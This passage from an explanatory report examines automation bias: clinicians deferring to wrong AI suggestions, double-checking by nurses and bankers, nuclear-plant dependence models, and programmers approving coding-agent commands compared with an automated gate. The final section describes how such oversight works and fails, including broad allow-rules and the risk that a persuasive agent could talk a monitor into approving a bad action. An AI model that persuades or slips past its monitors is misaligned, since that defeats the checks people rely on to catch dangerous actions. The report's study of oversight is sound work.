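The last column is calculated from the other two, weighted for 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions. Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the mammograms would have scored 70%. The inexperienced radiologists scored lower than that, and the very experienced ones scored about the same.

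The inexperienced radiologists rejected about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones. If those corrections were their only rejections of wrong suggestions, they rejected right and wrong suggestions about equally often, as a check that merely certifies would. They probably rejected somewhat more of the wrong ones, because some of them must have replaced one wrong category with another. The very experienced radiologists rejected at least 46% of the wrong suggestions and 18% of the right ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

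Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that rated a mammogram as more suspicious than it was. In those cases, they averaged 4.0 on the study's scale of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

The main weakness is that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions, which the researchers acknowledge, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The fall from 80% to 20% therefore doesn't measure the effect of wrong suggestions alone, because right suggestions presumably raised the 80% and some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate anyway. Sánchez adds that real systems make far fewer than 12 errors in 40 and that no patient depended on the answers, so the study doesn't show how large the effect is in routine screening.

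### Doctors given wrong answers by language models

A later study measured what doctors would have answered without the suggestion. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors hold 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on a language model generated possible diagnoses in every consultation but displayed them to the doctors in only about half. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they saw it and 38.8% of the time if they didn't.

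So most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened anyway, because the doctors also got wrong the cases that the assistant got wrong. The suggestion may have added the remaining 17 percentage points, but with so few doctors even that could be chance. Across all the consultations, the assistant raised the share in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the right one from 62% to 75%. One author works for the company that makes the assistant. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice did push accuracy significantly below the unaided level.

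Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, asked 28 physicians to each diagnose five patients from their records. The physicians answered once before seeing any advice, again after seeing ten diagnoses suggested by a language model, and a final time after reading the model's reasoning. Less experienced physicians improved significantly. But when the correct diagnosis wasn't among the ten, performance often stayed the same and sometimes fell. A physician who dropped a correct diagnosis after seeing the list had already read the record, so they probably reinterpreted the evidence to fit the list rather than failing to look at it.

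Many people hope an explanation will help the checker see where the machine went wrong. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. Some worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone, while the gains from the other two formats (5.0 and 2.5 points) could be due to chance.

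Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explanations help physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses don't support this. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists' answers matched the wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer. The gain with step-by-step reasoning probably came mostly from cases where the model was right, which were also slightly more common in that format (80% against 75%).

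The ranked list had the worst result. When its first choice was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 63% of the time if the explanation was sound and 80% if it wasn't. This is surprising because doctors are taught to list alternatives so that they don't settle on one too early. Perhaps five ranked options with reasons looked as though somebody had already weighed the alternatives. The comparison rests on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, though, and they were not always for the same patients.

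An explanation should help most when it points to something easier to verify than the answer itself, such as a particular shadow on a scan. A fluent argument that takes as long to verify as the diagnosis does little more than give the checker a reason to agree. Sánchez warns that explanations can raise trust in wrong output, as do Liu and colleagues.

Seeded errors may also exaggerate the danger in ordinary work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a program could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from notes by doctors who hadn't. The doctors evidently weren't copying the assessment wholesale, but the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

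### Reputation and peer review

People defer to other people much as they defer to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or a human expert.

*Nobel and novice* (2022), by Jürgen Huber and colleagues, provides the clearest example of a producer's reputation affecting reviewers' judgments. The researchers invited more than 3,300 people in their field to review the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague, and varied which author's name, if any, appeared on it. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the little-known author's name. In a smaller experiment at an orthopaedics journal in 2016, Kanu Okike and colleagues found that 87% of reviewers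 recommended accepting an invented paper when they could see its eminent authors' names, and 68% when they couldn't.

These are approval rates, so they don't show whether reviewers overlooked flaws in the famous authors' work or noticed them and excused them. The 1998 peer-review trial described earlier points to the second explanation, because seeing authors' names seemed to affect reviewers' recommendations but not how many weaknesses they mentioned. In that trial, though, reviewers who saw the names were harsher, so names may help or hurt depending on who the authors are.

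A reviewer could defend the favourable treatment because laureates probably make fewer basic mistakes, so an odd step in their argument is more likely to be sound than one in a beginner's paper. But the editor can see the name too. If both give credit for it, they count the reputation twice and give the paper itself less weight than either intends.

### When it makes sense to check less

Trusting a reliable producer saves time that the checker can spend on something else. A closer check is worth making when

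p × H × (c₁ − c₀) > k

where p is the base rate, H is the harm a missed error does, c₀ and c₁ are the catch rates with a quick look and a closer one, and k is the cost of the extra effort.

Suppose a closer look at a permission prompt costs a dollar of the programmer's time and raises the catch rate from 14% to 60%, roughly the rates found in the two permission-prompt experiments described earlier. If 1% of commands are errors, the closer look is worth the dollar when an average error does more than about $220 of damage. If the agent improves until only 0.1% are errors, that threshold rises to about $2,200. A programmer who then gives most prompts only a quick look still lets fewer errors through, about 0.9 per 1,000 commands, compared with 4 when the error rate was 1% and every prompt got a closer look.

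Medicine has examples of this trade-off. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the standard two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44%. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which AI raised clinicians' accuracy on knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. That is fewer than 2 scans in 100, far fewer than the AI helped clinicians get right.

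But the bargain can go wrong, for instance when the checker relaxes more than the producer has improved. In the example, if the agent's error rate only halves, to 0.5%, and the programmer stops checking, 5 errors per 1,000 commands get through instead of 4. When a checker stops checking, approved work improves only if the producer's new error rate is lower than the old error rate multiplied by the checker's old miss rate.

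Good experience with a system is also weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. Dratsch and colleagues gave their radiologists ten correct suggestions in a row, but a system that was wrong 26% of the time would produce such a run about one time in 20. To rule out an error rate of 1% to the same standard, a checker would need to examine about 300 items in a row properly and find no errors. Items approved at a glance provide almost no evidence of reliability. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher describes finding that people who had come to rely on a system's direct answers later missed even obvious errors.

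The formula also uses the average harm, and experience is a poor guide to that when the expensive errors are rare. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in 1,000 commands. Nine cost $5 each to fix, and the tenth deletes data worth $50,000. The expected harm is about $50 per command, but a programmer who has seen only the small errors would estimate it at about five cents.

An aid that reduces the number of mistakes can still do more harm than good if the mistakes that remain are severe enough. In Skitka's flying task, students with the aid gave 83 correct responses on average at the 88 events where it was right, 11 more than students without it. At the 12 events where it failed, they gave about 6 fewer. Overall, the aid raised correct responses from 84 in 100 to 89. But if a mistake at one of the 12 events had done more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake elsewhere, the students would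 have been better off without the aid.

People also defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, according to evidence cited by Liu and colleagues. The formula predicts this for a large k. But output that is hard to verify is no more likely to be right, so people end up trusting the machine most when they know least about how well it performs. Developers' overconfidence when they review an agent's code may have a similar cause.

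Finally, the checker spends the effort k, but somebody else often suffers the harm H. The students in the flying task lost nothing by following a bad instruction, so hardly any check was worth the effort to them. A company that wants more careful checking could try to make the harm matter more to the checker.

### Making checkers accountable

*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) was an early test, in two groups of people, of whether accountability reduces automation bias. In the flight-simulator study, Mosier and colleagues told some airline pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may only be because conscientious pilots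 are more likely both to feel accountable and to check carefully.

In an experiment published in 2000, which Wilkins cites in a thesis on accountability, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-related errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Earlier written scenarios had pointed only to a failure to check as the reason people follow a machine's wrong instructions. The experiment also pointed to a belief that the machine's judgement was better.

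Later results on accountability are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified friends and enemies in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable for their performance. But BrainFacts reports that stressing people's responsibility for an AI-assisted hiring decision didn't help, while showing them ratings on several factors instead of one overall score did. Dratsch recommends accountability in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, though his experiment didn't test it.

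These results may mean that accountability works when people expect to explain particular decisions to someone who will look at them, and that a reminder of responsibility is too weak, but the studies differ in too many other ways to establish this. Accountability can also backfire if managers blame checkers for every miss and never for a needless rejection. Checkers can then protect themselves by rejecting more, which raises both the catch rate and the false rejection rate.

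Telling people to be careful has seldom worked well. In a second flying experiment, Skitka told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions and others that they must. Those told they must verify followed an average of 3.31 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen made no difference. Explaining the two kinds of error that people make with such aids, and how to avoid them, reduced the figure to 2.59, but it didn't reduce the number of events that students missed when the aid gave no prompt.

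### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a developer must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The developer must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on what the system produces.

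Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as education, credit scoring and criminal justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems on the market before those dates will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly. An ordinary coding agent is in neither category, so the article will not cover most permission prompts, but an agent that screens job applicants would be covered.

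Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias but doesn't require anyone to reduce it. A developer might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual. The duty falls on the developer, but the organisation using the system controls many causes of the bias, such as workload and training. Another article requires that organisation to choose competent, trained overseers with enough authority and support, but it doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that both the developer and the organisation should have to take measures that work, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective.

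The experiments suggest that awareness helps, but not much on its own. Students in Skitka's experiment were taught exactly what Article 14 says overseers should know, and they still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% under the ordinary training. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, each with 20 hours of AI training, reasoned less accurately when a language model gave them answers with planted errors. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

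The clause will also be hard to enforce. One bad approval doesn't prove automation bias, since the overseer might have made the same mistake alone, as the family doctors often did. Proving it requires comparing many decisions with the right answers, which may not exist for questions such as fairness in hiring. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing every oversight arrangement for the bias could be the gold standard, but they expect lawmakers to find that too expensive to require.

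## What a second checker adds

When one checker misses too many errors, the usual remedy is to add another. Many hospitals have two nurses check high-risk medicines, and banks ask several people to approve a large payment. A second checker helps a great deal if the two people's failures are unrelated, but they seldom are, so the gain is usually smaller and sometimes disappears.

### The arithmetic of two checks

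Suppose two people check the same work and either of them can stop it. The first checker, with a catch rate of c₁, misses a share 1 − c₁ of the errors. If the second is as good at catching those errors as any others, a share 1 − c₂ of them gets past both. So:

joint catch rate = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives the example of two inspectors who each catch 70% of faults. Together they would catch 91%, and a third inspector would raise that to 97.3%.

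False rejections add up in the same way. If each checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound items, a pair rejects about 4%, so the pair catches more errors partly because it rejects more readily. A single checker who catches 66% of errors could catch 76% by lowering their threshold for rejection until they also rejected 4% of sound items. Two such checkers working independently would catch 88%.

The formula usually overstates the gain, partly because people share blind spots. This happens even if the checkers never meet. Suppose half of all errors are easy, so that each checker catches 95% of them, and half are hard, so that each catches 37%. Each checker then catches 66% overall, and the formula again predicts 88% for the pair. In fact the pair catches nearly all the easy errors but only 60% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. For two equally able checkers:

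joint miss rate = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across errors

The more errors differ in difficulty, the less a second checker adds. In the simulated chemotherapy clinic described earlier, none of the ten nurses caught an order that was unsuitable for the patient, so a second nurse from the same clinic would probably have missed it too.

The second checker may also know the first one's result, in what researchers call a primed check. A nurse who hears "this is five milligrams of morphine" before looking at the syringe may see what she expects, much as radiologists did after a wrong AI suggestion.

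Finally, each checker may rely on the other. People tend to put less effort into a task in a group than they would alone, which psychologists call social loafing. In classic experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. Cymek describes a study in which two people monitored an automated system in a simulated chemical plant at the same time. Together, the pair verified no more of the system's decisions than one person working alone. Loafing can affect the first checker as well as the second, so adding a checker can lower c₁.

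### A randomised test with nurses

The best test of the formula is a randomised trial from March 2026. In 41 two-hour simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to give medicines, some with planted errors. Each pair used both single checks and independent double-checks, in random order. In an independent double-check, each nurse separately verified details such as the drug and the dose. The simulations included 1,160 doses and 640 chances to detect an error.

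Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and independent double-checks caught 77.7%. The formula predicts 88.6% for two such single checks, so the pairs achieved about half the predicted gain. If the first nurse checked as well as she would have alone, the second caught only about a third of the errors the first missed.

Even that may overstate what the second nurse adds. The catch rate was 17% higher in relative terms with double-checks, but 11% higher after statistical adjustment. An 11% increase would put the joint catch rate at about 74%, with the second nurse catching roughly a fifth of the errors the first had missed.

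The average also hides a large difference by experience:

| Nurses | Single check | Independent double-check | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Experienced nurses came close to the prediction. Early-career nurses showed no gain, and their apparent fall of six points could easily be chance. Both predictions are approximate because they assume that the two members of each pair were equally good at checking.

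The researchers also found that early-career nurses caught 26% more errors alone than as the first checker of a pair. If they caught 73% of errors alone, they caught only about 58% when they knew a colleague would check after them. The second nurse would then have caught about a fifth of the errors the first nurse missed, leaving the pair at 67%, still below the rate for one nurse alone.

The same nurses did worse as first checkers than alone, which differences in difficulty between errors can't explain. That makes this comparison better evidence of social loafing than the pairs' shortfall against the formula. Differences in difficulty could explain the whole shortfall if the miss rate had a standard deviation of about 33 percentage points across errors, which is plausible given how much catch rates vary between kinds of error.

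Double-checks took about five minutes longer per set of medicines, though the true figure could be between two and eight. Some of the benefit may come from this extra time, and a single nurse who spent five more minutes might also catch more errors. The researchers concluded that independent double-checking may not suit every situation, and that improving single checks may work better. That seems fair for early-career nurses. But among experienced nurses, pairs missed 18% of errors, compared with 37% for nurses checking alone, and that difference could well be worth five minutes for a dangerous drug.

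### Double-checks on real wards

Nurses in a simulation do independent double-checks because the researchers ask them to, but nurses on real wards rarely do them. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts.

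Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses followed that policy for 36 doses, or 1%. Another 92.5% received a primed check, in which one nurse told the other something she was meant to verify for herself. The remaining 6.5% received an incomplete check or none.

Doses with a complete second check had 72 errors per 100, and doses without one had 71. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and working conditions, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a second check, but the true effect could be anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. The checking nurses spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each dose. Across the hospital, this took about 133 hours of nurses' time a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

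Priming does not fully explain the lack of benefit, given another result from the same wards. A second check was optional for 1,577 other doses, and nurses chose to do one for 416. Only seven of those checks were independent, yet the checked doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 for the rest, and the odds of an error were 29% lower after adjustment.

A nurse who asks for a second check by choice may have a particular doubt, which gives the colleague something specific to look at. Less experienced nurses asked more often, which fits this explanation. But nurses also asked more often when they weren't doing two tasks at once, so they may have been working more carefully. The researchers adjusted for such differences as well as they could, but without randomisation they can't rule them out.

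The comparison for required checks has a similar weakness, because doses went without a full second check only when nurses broke the rules. If nurses mostly skipped the check for simple doses, the study would understate the benefit of checking. The observers also counted almost any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error. Some of these errors, such as a wrong infusion rate, can happen after the second nurse has left.

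Randomised simulations are more favourable to double-checking. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, tested 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses. Most pairs in both groups missed the planted errors, but seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check (33%) identified them, compared with two of the 22 assigned to single checks (9%). The formula predicts only 17% from two checks at 9%. Nine detections are too few to show that pairs can do better than the formula predicts, though in principle they could if the two people know different things or talk a problem through.

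Alsulami (2013), in *Medication errors in children*, also found in a simulation that two nurses were more likely than one to notice administration errors and drugs the patient shouldn't have. Giving the medicines took about the same time either way, but the check required a second nurse for that time.

In the ward studies, nurses did their usual second check, while researchers in the simulations could require a proper one. The simulations also measured whether nurses noticed specific errors that a check could reveal, which makes a benefit easier to detect than counting everything that went wrong. Planted errors were common, with more than one for every two doses in the 2026 trial, and checkers tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common.

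The wider literature doesn't settle how much double-checking helps on wards. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) covers 13 studies, only three of them of good quality. One of those three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one measured only how often nurses did the checks. Across the review, nurses did between 52% and 97% of the double-checks that policy required. Only three of the 13 studies reported whether they had distinguished independent from primed checks, so most of the evidence can't show whether independence matters.

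Even where double-checking helps, the benefit can be small. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checks and 2.98 with single checks. That is a 29% reduction, or one fewer error in about 1,160 medicines. If each check took 6.4 minutes, as at the Sydney hospital, preventing that error would take about 124 hours of a nurse's time. The actual time could be much lower, because the older study found so few errors that it probably missed most of them.

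Nurses rarely check independently. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague made independent checks harder. They also cite earlier work suggesting that each checker may leave responsibility to the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's preparation. They warn that a second signature on the chart doesn't prove that anyone checked independently.

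### Seeing the first checker's result

Two laboratory experiments by Cymek tested what happens when the second checker can see the first one's work. In each, people inspected images resembling mammograms, in which targets were rare. About 20 worked alone, and another 40 worked in pairs, with one partner checking after the other.

In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked. Cymek found no sign of social loafing in either inspector. Teams found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. In the second experiment, the second inspector could see the marks. Second inspectors searched for less time than first inspectors, found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. These teams also found more targets than people working alone.

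Seeing the first result reduced the second person's effort without removing the benefit of having two checkers. An inspector who sees marks on an image can still search the unmarked areas herself, unlike a nurse who hears the name of a drug. Sharing the first result may do more damage when it concerns what the second person has to judge.

The partner's reliability also matters. In another experiment that Cymek reviews, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague didn't. In a third, telling people that their partner was very experienced had no measurable effect. That partner found only 66% of the flaws, so participants could see that their own work was still useful. A second checker may then relax most when the first is good, which is when relaxing does the least damage.

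### Dependence in nuclear-plant analysis

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have to estimate the probability that one person makes a mistake and another misses it, because an accident may require both. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, explains in its guidance why they can't just multiply the two people's separate failure rates. The failures may be dependent, meaning that one changes the likelihood of the other, so the probability of both is the probability that the first person fails times the probability that the second fails *given that the first has failed*.

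The standard method comes from Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (1980). They start by assuming that one checker misses 10% of errors in routine checking with a written list, 20% without one, 5% in a special one-off check and 1% in a hands-on check that involves taking measurements. They had no data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from their experience in weapons production and from industrial studies in which inspectors found 30% to 90% of defects. Their 10% looks optimistic compared with the 21% of errors missed by hospital pharmacists and the 34% missed by single nurses in the 2026 trial, although they allow for a range of 5% to 50%.

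The analyst then raises the second checker's miss rate according to how closely the two people's work is linked. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that the handbook's five equations are versions of a single one:

second checker's miss rate, given that the first missed = a + (1 − a)k

Here k is the second checker's miss rate when working independently, and a is the degree of dependence. If a is 0, the second checker does as well as they would alone. If a is 1, they miss everything the first missed. The table applies the equation to two equally good checkers, first with the handbook's 10% miss rate and then with the 33.7% from the nurses' trial.

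| Dependence | a | Joint catch rate if each misses 10% | Joint catch rate if each misses 33.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 99.0% | 88.6% |
| Low | 5% | 98.6% | 87.5% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 97.7% | 85.5% |
| High | 50% | 94.5% | 77.5% |
| Complete | 100% | 90.0% | 66.3% |

Swain and Guttmann tell analysts to assume high dependence when several people check the same work, and to give no credit for more than two checkers. Under that assumption, the predicted figure for the nurses is 77.5%, and they achieved 77.7%.

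The close match is partly luck. Yang and Park note that the handbook documents no basis for its values of a, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. The nurses' results imply a value of 49%, but the uncertainty in the pairs' catch rate alone means it could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

For experienced nurses, a was about 17%, close to moderate dependence. No value of a fits the early-career nurses, because they caught fewer errors in pairs than alone. That drop may be due to chance, but the equation can't represent a first checker who is less careful because someone else will check later, since it raises only the second checker's miss rate.

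Yang and Park have begun to replace the assumed values with measurements. They used errors that students made while running a simulated reactor to estimate *a* for eight pairs of actions, and the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases in which both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so the figures are weak evidence about two separate checkers. In their preliminary analysis, errors were less closely linked when the two actions were on different screens.

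The handbook also describes a supervisor who tells an operator to reopen a valve and later has to notice if the operator didn't do it. Operators fail to carry out a single spoken instruction only about once in 1,000 times, so supervisors seldom look. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a supervisor would miss such a failure 90% of the time, and they advise analysts not to count the supervisor as a safeguard.

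### Three approvals at Citibank

In August 2020, three people at Citibank approved a payment that sent out nearly $900 million by mistake. The bank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to pay the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them the whole outstanding principal, using its own money.

Citibank required one person to enter such a payment, a second to check it and a third to give final approval, so each payment had two checkers. Judge Jesse Furman, who heard the resulting lawsuit in a New York federal court, described how all three people missed the error.

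To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan, then divert the principal to an internal account, which required filling in three fields. The person entering the payment filled in only one, and all three people involved believed that this was enough. According to the request for final approval, the principal would go to the internal account, and the approver agreed that it looked good. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but didn't show the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning didn't reveal the mistake.

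If each checker would normally catch 66% of errors, the formula gives only about a 12% chance that both would miss this one. But anyone who shared the mistaken belief about the fields would have approved the payment, including a fourth approver, so in the handbook's terms the dependence was complete. The request for approval also primed the last checker, though he would probably have made the same mistake without it.

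This one failure doesn't show how often the procedure catches errors, because it may have stopped many others that never reached a court. Citibank noticed the mistake the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, and Furman ruled in February 2021 that they could. Mayer Brown's *2nd Circ Gives Citi Win in 500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports that an appeals court overturned his decision, partly because the debt wasn't yet due and the transfer was unusual enough to alert the lenders to a mistake.

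The lenders could see how much money had arrived, but Citibank's three approvers were looking at account fields they had misunderstood. If the screen had shown the total about to leave the bank beside the $7.8 million in interest, any of the three could have spotted the error without understanding the fields.

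## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

A programmer who answers permission prompts has a job much like that of Citibank's approvers, but does it alone and far more often. Anthropic says developers have to make dozens or hundreds of these security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. In the company's test, people stopped about one in seven dangerous commands. An automated gate, a program that allows or blocks an agent's actions without human approval, stopped nearly nine in ten of the same commands.

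### What a permission prompt shows

Anthropic's Claude Code documentation gives the example of an agent that wants to run a project's tests. The prompt shows a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and a note that it requires approval. The user can approve the command, approve it and stop being asked about such commands, approve it and hand later decisions to the gate, or refuse. If the user refuses and gives a reason, the agent tries something else, but without a reason it usually stops work.

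The user sees each action alongside a description written by the agent. The automated gate never sees that description. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company removes the agent's own words because a persuasive agent could talk the gate into a bad decision. The gate's check is therefore closer to independent than the user's, which is influenced by the agent's description.

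Agents take many actions without asking for approval. Claude Code lists and searches files without asking, but in manual mode it asks before most edits, shell commands and network access. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works freely inside a restricted area of the computer and asks only when it needs to go outside it. Some form of approval during a task is very common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found it in 15 production systems, including one that lets the person edit an action before approving it.

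Users can also remove prompts themselves. Choosing "don't ask again" for `npm test` saves an allow-rule that lets the agent run any command starting with those words, in this and every later session on the project. Rules match a command's text, not its effects, so a rule for `git *` covers everything the version-control program Git can do, and one for `python *` covers any Python program, including one the agent has just written.

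Such broad rules are common. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for interpreters such as Python, which permit nearly as much. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts switched off. A broad rule exempts a program's dangerous uses from review along with its routine ones, so a user may still be answering prompts about harmless commands after approving the riskiest ones in advance.

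### One dangerous command per session

In the experiment described earlier, which Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each met one planted command. They refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), and the gate blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the gate blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that the gate allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

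| | Gate blocked | Gate allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Sampling error can't explain the gap, since it puts the testers' true catch rate between about 11.5% and 16%.

Adding the testers to the gate would have caught few additional commands. They caught 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the gate missed, which would have raised the total caught from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the gate's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, for a joint rate of 90.5%. Even then, they would have added only 1.5 percentage points, because the gate had already caught most of the commands.

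The testers caught 5% of the dangerous commands that the gate missed and 15% of those it blocked, so the two seem to share blind spots. In the equation from the nuclear-plant handbook, the degree of dependence comes to about 62%, between "high" and "complete". With only six catches, the true figure could be from roughly 20% to 85%. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a few, one awkward command could account for most of the gate's misses, and the overlap might be very different with other commands.

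Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the gate's rate stayed flat. Tiredness or habit probably contributed, but unless Anthropic chose the position of the dangerous command at random, part of the drop may come from differences in which testers got that far. People who click quickly get through more prompts, and they may have been careless from the start.

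Fatigue can explain only a small part of the result. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved 83% of the dangerous commands, so regular breaks would leave most of the problem in place.

### How far the experiment can be trusted

Besides having no project of their own at risk, the testers knew less about the code than a programmer working on a familiar project. Someone who knows a project may notice at once that a command touches the wrong server, because they know which servers it normally uses. But Anthropic describes the planted commands as clearly dangerous, so testers presumably didn't need such knowledge to recognize most of them. Anthropic also calls the testers paid developers in a chart, which suggests they had relevant experience.

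Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the result whether everyone catches one in seven or one person in seven catches nearly all of them. Assigning the dangerous decisions to selected reviewers would help a company only if some people are reliably better than others at catching these commands.

The published comparison also lacks false rejection rates, so the gate may have caught more only because it blocked more actions overall. Separate tests suggest otherwise. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its own staff. Users refuse about 3% of prompts. The gate therefore seems to catch more while blocking less, though the comparison is approximate because these rates come from different sets of actions.

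Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome. It designed the test, chose the commands and published the results while announcing that the gate would become the default. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large for small design choices to explain, but the human catch rate could depend heavily on them.

### Other experiments with approval prompts

Three other sources have measured how people respond to unwanted agent actions. None repeated Anthropic's design, and people caught far more in all three than in Anthropic's study.

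| Source | Checkers | Share of actions that were bad | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One action per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% | 60% | 6% |
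| scalex.dev | Players of a browser game | About 34% | About 66% | Not reported overall |

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, from scalex.dev, covers more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions in a game where players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock, knowing that some are threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer. If Anthropic's testers could recognise a clearly dangerous command equally well, they looked properly at only about 15% of the prompts. This estimate is rough because the commands and people differed, but it suggests that most testers didn't look and would have recognised the danger if they had.

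This fits the low-prevalence effect described earlier. Players met a threat in about every third command, while Anthropic's testers had no reason to expect one. The table can't isolate the effect of rarity, because the games and studies also differed in their warnings, time limits and types of error. But in ordinary work, dangerous commands are rare and arrive without warning, and Anthropic's experiment comes closest to those conditions.

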